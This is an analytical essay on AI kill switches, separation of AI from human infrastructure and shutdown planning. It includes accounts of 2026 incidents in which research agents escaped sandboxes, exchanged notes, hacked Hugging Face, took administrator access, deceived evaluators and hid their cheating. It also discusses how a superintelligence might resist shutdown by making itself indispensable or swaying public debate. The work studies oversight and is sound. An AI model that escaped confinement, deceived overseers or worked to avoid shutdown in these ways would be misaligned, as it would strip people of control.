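Smith and colleagues ran their robot-insurgency exercise four times in 2025, with 50 participants in all. About a third were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts. Participants played the president's national security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread worldwide and were taking over factories.

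In every run, participants doubted that the United States could shut down the affected kinds of machines on a large scale. They wanted to switch off only the riskiest ones, but they didn't know which those were or which infrastructure to disconnect first. Some thought shutdown switches would have to be physically built into the machines, in case the attackers had compromised the software. Many of the robots might also be imported, in which case the government would need foreign manufacturers' help.

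The participants also needed to know who was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation, but if a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. They thought doing both would be very difficult. Each exercise was a two-hour discussion of an invented crisis, so it shows what experienced people found missing when they tried to plan a shutdown, but not whether one would succeed. Separation would supply some of what was missing, including a register of AI systems and a way to trace what each had done.

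Gruetzemacher offers the beginnings of a plan, which treats accidents, such as many AI agents setting one another off faster than people can follow, differently from incidents in which an AI deliberately resists control. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading in a falling stock market or shut down an overheating reactor. They break the connection quickly and are easy to reset. Against a hostile AI, officials would take increasingly severe measures, with more senior approval at each step, and keep each measure in place until they had confirmed that the threat was gone.

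The measures fall into three classes. Class 0 affects at most one facility. Class 1 restricts groups of data centres, networks or robots. Class 2 shuts down essential infrastructure such as electricity, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher expects the scale of the response to jump sharply after Class 0, because an AI that has spread beyond one data centre is probably in more than two or three. The barrier around the first data centre is therefore especially valuable, since even a severe incident inside it may need only a local response.

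Under this plan, responders first contain the AI and then neutralise it. Containment can succeed while dormant copies remain, for example on people's phones and home computers. If officials restore the networks too soon, the AI could spread again. To neutralise the AI, Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a diagnostic safe mode and using hunter AIs, since there is more time at this stage. Leaving the networks off indefinitely or replacing the hardware would be surest, but few governments would accept the disruption or expense. The plan doesn't cover how to detect an incident or confirm that it is real, although every step on the ladder depends on both.

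### Problems with the switch

A reset switch in every device would be a very attractive target, because anyone who could forge the reset signal could lock AI software around the world. An ASI could also forge the order that terminates a single AI, and use it against rivals or against AIs that people relied on for defence. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy propose protecting the reset signal with key-safes and watchdogs. Because the signal locks out only AI software, a forged one should leave human programs running. This limits the damage, provided the cryptography is sound and the device can tell the two kinds of software apart.

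Dividing control among several people, as in the Guillotine design, would make misuse harder. Suppose any three of seven keyholders can activate the switch, and an ASI has a 10% chance of winning over each of them, independently. It would need at least five keyholders to block the switch, which has a probability of about 0.02%, but only three to activate it falsely, which has a probability of about 2.6%. Requiring more keyholders would reduce false activations but make the switch easier to block. The calculation also leaves out what the keyholders could do to the public. Participants in two of the RAND exercises raised concerns about security and civil rights when discussing putting shutdown switches in many products.

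#### The cost of a false alarm

A shutdown is worth ordering if it would cost less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability that the threat is real. Suppose it would prevent $10 trillion of harm if the threat is real. If the only option is an internet shutdown that costs $1 trillion, officials should wait until they are more than 10% sure of the threat. If they can lock out just the AI for $10 billion, that threshold falls to 0.1%.

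The figures are invented, but the reasoning is the best argument that separation makes shutdown easier. If a shutdown does less harm, officials can act on weaker evidence, and therefore sooner, when there are probably fewer copies of the AI to remove. If they can also undo the first step, as with safe mode, a mistake does even less harm.

Automatic activation needs more caution. Gruetzemacher thinks circuit-breakers are generally unsuitable for the most severe measures, because a false alarm could be disastrous. The same plan requires a circuit-breaker to disconnect the system if somebody tampers with the breaker. This is sensible for one data centre, but in a worldwide switch it would let a saboteur cause a shutdown by damaging the mechanism.

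#### Countries that stay out

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy want every country to require the switch in all new devices. They admit that a rogue ASI controlling even one country would jeopardize their plan, and they ask what would happen if that country were China, Russia or the United States. Gruetzemacher also concedes that no nation could manage an incident with a widely distributed AI without either getting other nations' cooperation or violating their sovereignty.

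An agreement among most countries could still be worth having. It would deny the AI many of its computers and much of its network, which might be enough to contain it. But it couldn't guarantee that the AI was erased, because a single server in a country outside the agreement could hold a complete copy.

#### An opponent with reasons to resist

An AI can usually pursue its goal better if it keeps running, whatever the goal, so it may have a reason to prevent shutdown even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, has argued that an ASI needn't care about self-preservation, because natural selection wouldn't have produced it. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy consider the question unresolved and plan for an ASI that fiercely resists shutdown.

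They expect an ASI to try to disable the switch, threaten to destroy humanity in return, or move somewhere people can't reach. They also want to restrict its unsupervised access to living matter and nanomaterials, because it might use them to store data outside ordinary computers.

In their view, the easiest way for an ASI to defeat the dead-man switch would be to persuade people to give it up, by influencing public debate. The switch is meant to work even if an ASI kills or bribes the people in charge, but it would not stop a parliament from voting to remove it. The proposal includes rules against unsupervised contact between ASIs and political leaders, and against ASIs taking part in public debate about themselves. These might help before a crisis. But the switch would have costs and false alarms, so an ASI could argue against it without lying.

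### What the law requires

Current law requires far less than a global kill switch. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid, be able to halt it safely, for example with a stop button. The Act's duties take effect in stages over several years, with those for high-risk systems among the last. The Act also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, so this rule doesn't cover a model still under development in a laboratory.

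Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, note that the Act doesn't address an AI that escapes human control, and they say it is debatable whether such shutdown mechanisms would work in practice. A stop button halts the system that the operator is overseeing but not copies elsewhere.

A California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down completely, though only the copies under the developers' control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A narrower California law, SB 53, followed in 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to be able to shut down their models.

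In early 2025, Druzin and colleagues found that existing regulation didn't address the risk that AI could cause human extinction. They argue that international law already obliges states to act, because the right to life and the precautionary principle together require them to guard against grave risks before the science is certain. If courts accepted this argument, states would have a general duty to regulate AI, but governments would still have to decide whether that duty included kill switches or a register of every copy of a dangerous model.

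## Could people manage without the AI after switching it off?

A law requiring kill switches would not ensure that anyone used them. Suppose an ASI schedules a country's operating theatres, balances its power grid and screens its bank payments, and officials begin to suspect it of planning something terrible. Patients may die that week if officials switch it off, and the harm they fear may never happen. Officials who would have to answer for the deaths will want strong evidence before they act.

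By the earlier rule for false alarms, each service that would stop with the ASI raises the certainty people need before switching it off. An ASI trying to stay on could therefore make itself useful instead of hiding or fighting. It could do this without breaking any rule, and it might look exactly like an ASI that was only being helpful.

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy warn that such an ASI would be above the law because officials would fear sabotage or the loss of its services. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to switch an AI off and still find it hard to do so, because it has no workable alternative. They focus on whether people can take a task back from the AI in practice, whatever their formal rights.

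A backup helps if a service disappears, but it helps much less against sabotage. An ASI with direct control of a power grid might wreck large transformers before the shutdown took effect, and replacements can take years to arrive. The surest protection is to keep the ASI away from the controls.

### Services that keep running without the ASI

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's third principle, preserving progress, covers both dangers. Several rules support its demand for a basic version of every new service that works without the ASI:

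- Public services use only narrow AI tools, each built for a limited kind of task, and never an ASI. An ASI may write the tools. Anyone who builds a service on a running ASI anyway should be prepared to live without it.
- Users behave like buyers. They can install a service without much help from an ASI and drop it at any time without giving a reason.
- AI-written programs stay fixed once the repository has certified them.
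- ASIs keep backups in the shelters.

They would also like an archive of the knowledge and technical recipes that ASIs produce, but they expect commercial interests to preserve these anyway. That seems optimistic, since a company with a valuable process has good reason to keep it secret. They also expect ASIs to produce results that people don't understand. A factory can follow a recipe that nobody understands, but if a supplier changes an ingredient, nobody will know how to adjust the recipe.

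The definition of a "basic version" is odd because it includes all existing features. A program that does the same job every day, such as the prescription checker, could meet that standard. But if a service consists of making new judgements, such as diagnosing a disease no doctor has seen before, a version with every feature would have to be about as capable as the ASI. The only rule left for such services is to be prepared to live without them.

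Separation makes this principle easier to apply. If all AI-written programs are registered and run in their own compartment, a hospital can list the services that rely on a running ASI. It can also lock the compartment for an hour on a quiet Sunday and see what stops. Where AI and human software are mixed, the hospital may not learn which services depend on the ASI until a real emergency. But even with separation, a hospital could know exactly how dependent it is and still not pay for backups.

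### A power grid with two kinds of scheduler

An electricity grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. Its operators forecast demand, decide which power stations will run, adjust their output every few minutes, and keep spare capacity in case a large station fails.

A region could give the scheduling to an ASI in two ways. In the live version, the ASI sends orders every few seconds to power stations, batteries and car chargers. In the fixed version, the ASI writes a scheduling program, the repository certifies it, and the operators run it on their own computers without further help from the ASI.

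| | Live ASI | Fixed program |
|---|---|---|
| What fails at shutdown | New orders stop. Automatic controls in the power stations correct small imbalances for a while, but operators soon have to take over. | Nothing, provided the kill signal spares the program. |
| What performance people give up | None until the shutdown, then all of the ASI's improvements. | Some savings from the start, and more as the grid changes. |
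| What people must keep up | A second scheduling system, enough spare power stations, and staff who practise using them. | Accurate data on the grid, and programmers who can understand and replace the code. |

In the live version, the physical changes to the grid are the hardest to reverse. An ASI that forecasts demand very well lets the grid company keep less spare capacity, run its lines closer to their limits and close old power stations. If the ASI were switched off after ten years of this, even experienced operators with good software might have to black out one district after another, because the stations they needed would no longer exist.

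The fixed program would instead become outdated. Operators could add a new wind farm to its data, but if a million electric cars began to feed power back into the grid, the program might need new code. With the ASI off, people would have to write that code, and if they couldn't understand the existing program, they might have to write a new one from scratch. The kill signal would stop this program, as it would the hospital's prescription checker, unless the designers exempted it. A cautious region would therefore keep its old human-written scheduler in working order as well.

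Suppose the region spends $10 billion a year on generating electricity, and the live ASI would save 8% of this while the fixed program would save 6%. Choosing the fixed program then costs $200 million a year in lost savings, plus perhaps $40 million for programmers and drills. If switching off the live ASI would cause a blackout costing $30 billion, the fixed program is the better choice whenever the chance of a shutdown is above 0.8% a year, or about once in 125 years.

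That threshold is low, so the region as a whole should probably choose the fixed program. But the grid company would collect much of the $240 million a year, while its customers would bear most of the cost of a blackout. If the company considered only its own finances, it would choose the live version.

### How much do people depend on AI now?

Many businesses are at least moving towards depending on live AI systems. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter were making at least moderate use of AI agents, and only one in five had a mature system for governing them. The share using agents is presumably lower among all companies, since the survey left out those that don't use AI. The figures also don't show how many of the companies would have to stop work if their agents stopped.

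Outages give more direct evidence. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the same morning, which *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called unusual. Some Grok services were disrupted for about three and a half hours after a failure at a computing centre in Memphis, which also affected other companies using the centre (Xinhua, *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages*, 2026). OpenAI fixed a routing error after about half an hour, but more errors followed. Nobody has confirmed a common cause. *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (Monitor, 2026), a report in a Slovenian computer magazine, said that Google's Gemini was practically unavailable too, and expressed surprise that the world did not stop.

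Failures of more ordinary technology in November did much more damage. *Grounded planes, dead email, lost satellites* (Frank, 2026) reported that technical failures grounded 20,000 flights in the United States, and that some Microsoft customers had trouble with e-mail and calendars for more than 24 hours. Microsoft blamed a network upgrade and a later network change. As of 15 November, officials had found no evidence of a cyberattack on Microsoft or the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reported that the Microsoft outage also hit police departments, schools and governments. It cites an estimate from the software company New Relic that a serious outage costs a business $1.85 million an hour on average.

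*‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Americans sent 6.4 million outage reports in one week in November to Downdetector, a website that tracks such failures. Downdetector's head of research saw "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend, so November may have been an unlucky month.

The outages suggest that people could still manage without AI assistants for a morning, and that they depend much more on e-mail and air traffic systems. They are weaker evidence about a permanent shutdown, because people can put off work when they expect a service back by lunchtime. Switching off an AI could also cut off e-mail, because AI systems often share data centres with other services. Jackson recommends that data centres develop ways to stop one customer's AI without cutting off everyone else, and notes that a misbehaving AI is currently hard to pick out among the other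 customers' systems. Separation would make such an AI easier to find and stop.

AI services have also become less reliable, by at least one measure. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), the network-testing company Ookla analyzed problem reports about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. Ookla counted a day as a major disruption if a service received more than ten times its usual number of reports. The four services had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. Some of the increase may reflect growth in users, because Ookla calculated each service's usual number of reports from the whole period. A service with many more users by 2026 would pass the threshold more easily.

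An AI's unreliability makes shutdown easier, because a company whose AI fails several times a quarter has to keep another way of working. If the AI ran without a fault for ten years, the company would probably cut the budget for the alternative.

### Who would pay for the backup?

Jackson's paper starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. Jackson expects AI to cause such accidents regularly, and advises infrastructure operators to keep older or manual ways of running their systems, even though these are less efficient and cost money to maintain. Jackson warns that if engineers redesign a system so that it cannot work at all without AI, its failures will be extremely difficult to deal with.

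The paper's new claim is that resilience could also win a country the economic race. Jackson imagines a country that gets advanced AI first and a runner-up whose AI accidents cost 5% less. Suppose AI brings each country $100 billion a year. The leader's accidents cost $98 billion, so it gains $2 billion a year. The runner-up's accidents cost $93.1 billion, so it gains $6.9 billion. Even if the leader had a ten-year head start, the runner-up would overtake it in a little over four years.

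But this works only if accidents cost nearly as much as AI earns. If the leader's accidents cost $10 billion, the runner-up's advantage shrinks to half a billion a year, and catching up would take 1,800 years. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less in milder futures. So until accidents become very expensive, a company is more likely to gain a competitive advantage by dropping its backup. Jackson also notes that a firm may hesitate to protect itself if accidents can spread to it from less careful partners.

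Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of society without any AI rebelling or any single step looking like a disaster. A company that lets AI make a decision can outcompete one that waits for a slower and more expensive person, so companies keep handing decisions over. As AI takes on more of the work, training people to do it becomes less profitable, and fewer people learn how.

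Their most important step is to argue that companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can replace people in most of these roles, companies and governments have less reason to serve them, and voting and consumer choice may not be enough to make up for it.

Loss of skills would make the grid harder to run after the AI was switched off, even if the kill switch still worked. If a control room has 40 operators who can schedule power stations by hand, loses a tenth of those remaining each year and trains no replacements, it will have 14 left after ten years. Those 14 will also be badly out of practice unless the company runs regular drills.

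In the sociological critique *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening to them and organise, and history contains many reversals that nobody would have predicted from existing trends. For backups, this could mean a union that defends operators' jobs or a regulator that requires a yearly day of manual operation. But Jedlička also lists attachment to AI among the social forces at work, and people attached to an AI may oppose switching it off.

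Jedlička is right that the drift is not inevitable. But people usually organise in response to something they can see, such as job losses or a blackout. They are unlikely to protest when somebody quietly stops maintaining a spare scheduling system. The backups would be safer if the law required regular, genuine tests. In the same week as Microsoft's outage, Frank reported, the business-software company Workday had to restrict access to some of its systems because of a problem in its emergency backup equipment.

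Sienicki and Sienicki add that a backup must not depend on whatever has failed. Extra copies of an AI keep a service running when one computer breaks, but they can't serve as a replacement when the AI itself is the danger, and they make the AI harder to stop.

### What if the AI no longer needs people?

An AI also depends on people, who today supply its electricity, cooling and replacement chips. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy base their system of law on people's control of the resources a superintelligent AI would need, which they list as shelter, rewards, and skills and knowledge. Controlling skills and knowledge gives people little leverage over an AI that learns faster than any expert. Controlling electricity and chips seems to give them much more.

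They also want ASIs to have a "Mutual Survival Interest", meaning that the end of humanity would guarantee the end of every ASI. This is roughly true today, though nobody arranged it. If people disappeared, fuel deliveries and repairs would stop, and the data centres would eventually shut down.

These ways of controlling an AI work at very different speeds. Cutting the power stops a computer at once, unless it has batteries or a generator. Withholding spare parts takes years to work. If a tenth of an AI's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, it would still have half of them after six and a half years and an eighth after twenty. During that time, it might learn to make its own chips.

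An AI would find it very hard to build an industrial base that didn't depend on people. The machines that print the most advanced chips come from one company, ASML in the Netherlands, which relies on a long chain of specialised suppliers. The AI would have to reproduce much of this industry, along with the mines, power stations and robots to support it, unless it found a simpler way to compute. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy do take the possibility of an independent AI seriously, and list a "technological ecosystem" beyond human reach among a superintelligence's possible responses to the kill switch.

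An ASI with its own power stations and chip factories would be more dangerous than one that was merely well hidden. Today, a rogue AI that destroyed the power grid would probably destroy itself too. A self-sufficient ASI could survive the collapse of the human economy, and people could no longer influence it by withholding electricity, parts or payment.

Careless separation could make the AI harder to switch off. A designer might take "keep the AI apart" to mean giving it its own power station, repair robots and chip factory, all on a remote site with no connection to human networks. The site would be easy to monitor, and the AI would share no equipment with systems people relied on. But the AI could keep itself running there indefinitely, and people might have no way to stop it without attacking the site.

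Separation in Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's sense only makes AI activity easy to recognise, so people can go on owning and supplying the machines. Separate equipment can even give people more control. If an AI's building has its own power line, with a circuit breaker that the AI cannot operate, people can cut its electricity without also cutting off the hospital next door. Some data centres already have their own gas turbines, but the AI inside still depends on people to deliver the gas and repair the turbines.

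It therefore makes sense to separate the AI's machines from human infrastructure but keep their supplies under human control. The site could store fuel for days rather than years, human technicians could do the repairs, and the chips could come from factories that the AI doesn't run. However, technicians may cost more than robots, and the AI could bribe or persuade them.

Competition would weaken this arrangement too. Mining companies, power stations and chip factories all have commercial reasons to replace workers with robots. If enough of them did, they could make an AI self-sufficient without intending to, and people would come to depend more on AI while it depended less on them.

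Wittkotter and Yampolskiy mention a friendlier outcome, in which an ASI stays only until people have enough narrow AI tools to look after themselves, and then the two separate. That could work if the ASI had no use for anything people need. If it wanted the same land and energy, people would have to rely on its goodwill or on force.

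## What has happened when AI systems were isolated in practice?

Today's AIs can't supply or repair themselves, so the companies that run them have every physical means of stopping them. But in 2026 several models got out of environments meant to confine them, and in the two best-documented cases people took hours or weeks to halt them. These cases test how well confinement works and whether it makes an AI easier to catch and stop, but they don't test Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's full design, since nobody has separated AI from human computing on that scale.

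### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI measured how well its models could hack with ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents have to find and exploit security flaws in software. It ran the test without the safeguards that protect its public products, to measure the models' full ability. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, though its public model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

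According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run was supposed to take place in a sandbox isolated from the internet, the company's other systems, and agents in other runs. This isolation was much weaker than an air gap because the sandboxes stayed connected to internal services that the agents needed for their work.

Both barriers failed. The agents exchanged notes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they expected to find the test answers there. Alspach reported that the incident affected four outside services. The timeline below combines the technical report with OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a news article, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

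| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left a note asking other agents for a file. | – |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet. | Around this time, a team at OpenAI noticed some of the notes and the forbidden access. |
| 27 June | Agents were exploring OpenAI's internal network. | A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the test and advised that they didn't need to stop the run. |
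| 4–5 July | The agents' activity made an internal service fail. | Staff took the service offline and closed the gaps they had found. |
| 7–8 July | Agents reached the internet again. | OpenAI had resumed the tests on 7 July. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, without knowing whose they were. |
| 19 July | Agents gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. | Another alert led to an investigation, and OpenAI began stopping the tests. |
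| 20 July | – | OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in and told Hugging Face. |
| 23–29 July | – | OpenAI shut down the research model and related versions, the last of them on 29 July. |

The alert that exposed the agents came 11 days after they regained internet access and 54 days after they first got it. People had found important clues much earlier. On 27 June, staff correctly identified the test behind the strange activity but let it keep running. Better labelling of AI activity would have added little at that point, because staff already knew that an AI was responsible and which test it was part of. They lacked a rule that an AI outside its boundary has to stop.

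According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the failure on 5 July also didn't know about the notes or understand their significance. They treated the incident as a security problem in one service, repaired the service and restarted the tests, but the repair lasted about a day.

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, when OpenAI made the estimate, it already understood the incident and had used that knowledge to get better at spotting this kind of behaviour. An earlier alert also wouldn't have helped if staff had again let the run continue.

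#### Ten days to shut down

Shutdown was slow too, even though OpenAI was dealing with its own model on its own machines. Early on 20 July, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, they believed they had shut down every job that used this family of models. On 29 July, they found and stopped one more version, which had been running with little traffic.

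OpenAI says the agents were looking for test answers. An AI trying to hide copies of itself would presumably have been harder to remove. The separation Wittkotter and Yampolskiy describe would require a complete register of running models, which should have exposed the last version on the first day. This is the best practical evidence that separation would make shutdown easier.

The incident also supports their argument that people have to remove an AI's files as well as stop it. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access without having to repeat the original work.

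#### The victim noticed sooner

Hugging Face shut the agents out within two days of the break-in, while OpenAI took 11 days to realise that its agents had left. Defences around human systems can evidently catch an AI that has got past the barrier around it. But it took another week to find out whose AI it was. Although the traces Hugging Face had collected included the name of an OpenAI server, the companies made the connection only when OpenAI got in touch and they compared evidence.

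### The September incident

OpenAI responded to the July incident by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model tries out actions and gets rewards for success. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes stricter sandboxes and much wider monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the AI's work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

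On 20 September, a research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted a public chatbot while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. Automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

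*接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026), a report from China's state broadcaster, gives the same times, citing OpenAI's incident report, but doesn't mention automatic shutdown. The failure is easy to believe because OpenAI's posts from August say the company was still working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases. Whatever failed on 20 September was therefore probably only weeks old.

Detection time had fallen from 11 days to 15 minutes. A clear boundary probably helped, because contact with an outside chatbot is an obvious violation in an environment that is supposed to be offline, but could have passed for ordinary research in one that allowed browsing. However, OpenAI had improved both its barriers and its monitors since July, and 吴 attributes the alarm to the monitors, so the two incidents can't show how much of the improvement came from isolation.

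Halting the run took about ten times as long as noticing the problem. If the 30-minute rule applied, staff took five times as long as it allowed. But they may not have ranked the alert among the most serious, since OpenAI considered the incident less severe than the one in July. The barrier and the alarm gave people an early warning but did not stop the model.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, its second pause in three months. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the security upgrades made after the July incident had not been enough. The company also abandoned the training run that had led to the escape and planned a new run. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), the abandoned run had already been penalising this kind of behaviour.

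ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer services kept running throughout the research pause because the company's research ran separately from its products. This is a small example of the selective shutdown that Wittkotter and Yampolskiy want. It was an easy case, though, since no hospital or power grid relied on an unreleased model. The pause disrupted OpenAI's own research, including its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it had put on hold in August.

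OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, a post from 23 October, describes how the company was resuming the training of its frontier (most capable) models with stronger defences. These models now train with stored web content and no live internet connection. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, linked the change to the series of incidents. The change removes the need to distinguish permitted from forbidden browsing during training, since any contact with the live internet is now a violation. But a model can't practise on anything that OpenAI hasn't stored.

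OpenAI also uses its strongest models to continually attack its own barriers. In the same post, OpenAI groups the agents' findings into three types: escaping from hardened virtual machines, finding new paths to the internet, and communicating between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. These are the same kinds of failure as in July, and in these tests the agents found them in barriers that engineers had deliberately strengthened.

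#### A halt within 35 seconds

OpenAI's most important change for shutdown is a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. A job also stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

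If the system had existed in September and the person who acknowledged the alarm had used it at once, the model would have stopped less than 19 minutes after its escape, instead of after nearly three hours. Almost all of that time would have passed before the alarm, and it could be enough for a serious theft. Over an unrestricted connection of 1 gigabit per second, a trillion-parameter model compressed 16 times could be copied out in 17 minutes. No such theft happened in September, but a fast halt is clearly safer when combined with a cap on outgoing data.

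The 35 seconds also cover only the narrowest kind of shutdown, which leaves the weights and any copies elsewhere in place. The system needs regular drills, because an automatic shutdown that nobody has tested under realistic conditions may fail again.

OpenAI has proposed a way to make such preparation a condition of training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, it argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, they would produce a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that the nuclear and aviation industries use. OpenAI says it hasn't yet reached this goal. A recent, successful shutdown drill would be good evidence to include.

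### Barriers that were missing or unclear

In July and August, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its hacking tests and found three in which Claude models had escaped the test environment and reached real computers on the internet. 北京商报 reported that the tests took place at an outside partner and that the models got out because somebody had configured the network isolation wrongly. Two of the affected companies didn't notice until Anthropic told them.

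Three escapes in 141,000 runs is a rate of about one in 47,000. This rate doesn't measure how often a working sandbox fails, because the total mixes runs in which the isolation worked with runs in which it didn't, and the escapes happened where it didn't. The episode shows that people need an independent check, before each run, that the isolation is in place. Anthropic responded by moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, freezing the configuration of some training environments and pausing training that wasn't essential.

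Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a small number of runs in which agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. OpenAI wrote in a separate account of outside tests that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they could and couldn't do on the internet. AISI thinks this may have contributed to the agents' behaviour.

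Here the line between allowed and forbidden behaviour was partly a matter of judgement. Every agent was supposed to have internet access, so a connection alone was not a sign of forbidden behaviour, as it would have been in OpenAI's offline environment. AISI paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It resumed most of the paused tests around 1 October.

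### How hard do models push against a barrier?

A sandbox's record against older models is weak evidence that it will contain a newer one. thezvi's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* describes an earlier case in which one set of instructions told an OpenAI model to post its results only on the company's internal chat, while another told it to publish them on a public website. The sandbox blocked the website. Earlier models had tried and given up, but this one kept trying for an hour and got through.

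The task also matters, because agents with no legitimate way to finish had the strongest reason to look for an illegitimate one. Before the July incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of these may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their notes during the incident. OpenAI now wants to train its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

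Instructions can also reduce how often an AI tries to get past a barrier. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Suppose a barrier stops nine attempts in ten. Improving it to stop 99 in 100 would cut escapes to a tenth, whereas a hundredfold drop in attempts would cut them to a hundredth. For today's models, then, changing what the AI tries to do may take less work and be more effective than rebuilding the sandbox, but it would lose that advantage with an ASI that ignored its instructions.

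A low rate of attempts wouldn't make the barrier unnecessary. If a model tried to get out in 1% of its runs, it would make about 1,400 attempts in a set of tests as large as Anthropic's 141,000.

None of these models was a superintelligence, and most weren't trying very hard to hide. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" was a fair word for the Hugging Face agents if it meant that they behaved far outside what OpenAI intended, not that they had malicious goals of their own. Some agents objected to the break-in and refused to take part. Others deceived the evaluators and tried to cover up their cheating, according to 吴, but they also left notes that investigators could later read. A superintelligence that wanted to escape would probably leave much less evidence, so the 15-minute alarm in September is closer to a best case than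 a typical one.

### Who finds out, and when?

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got past the restrictions on an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. TechSpot reported that the authorities didn't learn of this until September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records. The barrier protected a human system, and its failure seems to have done little damage. The delay in reporting was more serious, because for about three months the people responsible for the website didn't know they needed to look for other damage or close the gap.

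OpenAI was also slow to disclose that one of its models had taken over a page on a German wiki so that agents could exchange messages. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reported that the company kept quiet while dealing with the Hugging Face attack, in which agents had communicated in much the same way. OpenAI is now working on rules for disclosing such incidents. If it had disclosed the wiki case immediately, other developers could have checked their own systems for the same behaviour.

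These delays make it hard to judge how well isolation works. Most of the evidence comes from the companies whose barriers failed, and they chose what to investigate and when to publish it. The evidence also leaves out escapes that nobody noticed, and companies rarely announce that a sandbox held. After the July incident, OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the agents' behaviour and publish their own findings. It is the best-examined case so far. For most of the others, outsiders have little beyond the company's own account.

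## What can isolation not stop?

The models that escaped in 2026 got out through flaws that engineers could find and repair. Other dangers would remain even if every barrier worked as intended. The most basic is that people want output from the AI, and any output can change the world outside.

### The price of a useful answer

An AI that sent nothing out would neither harm nor help people. People benefit from an AI by acting on its output, for example by taking a drug it designed or running code it wrote. Its designers can decide how much output to allow, but output that is more useful usually also gives the AI more influence.

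An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a health ministry wants a drug against a resistant infection, and the oracle may answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Chemists list a million candidate molecules and ask whether the best one is in the first half of the list. Each "yes" or "no" halves the remaining candidates, so about 20 such answers identify a single molecule. The oracle might choose a bad molecule, but it can't add one of its own. It also can't tell the chemists if the right molecule is missing from the list.

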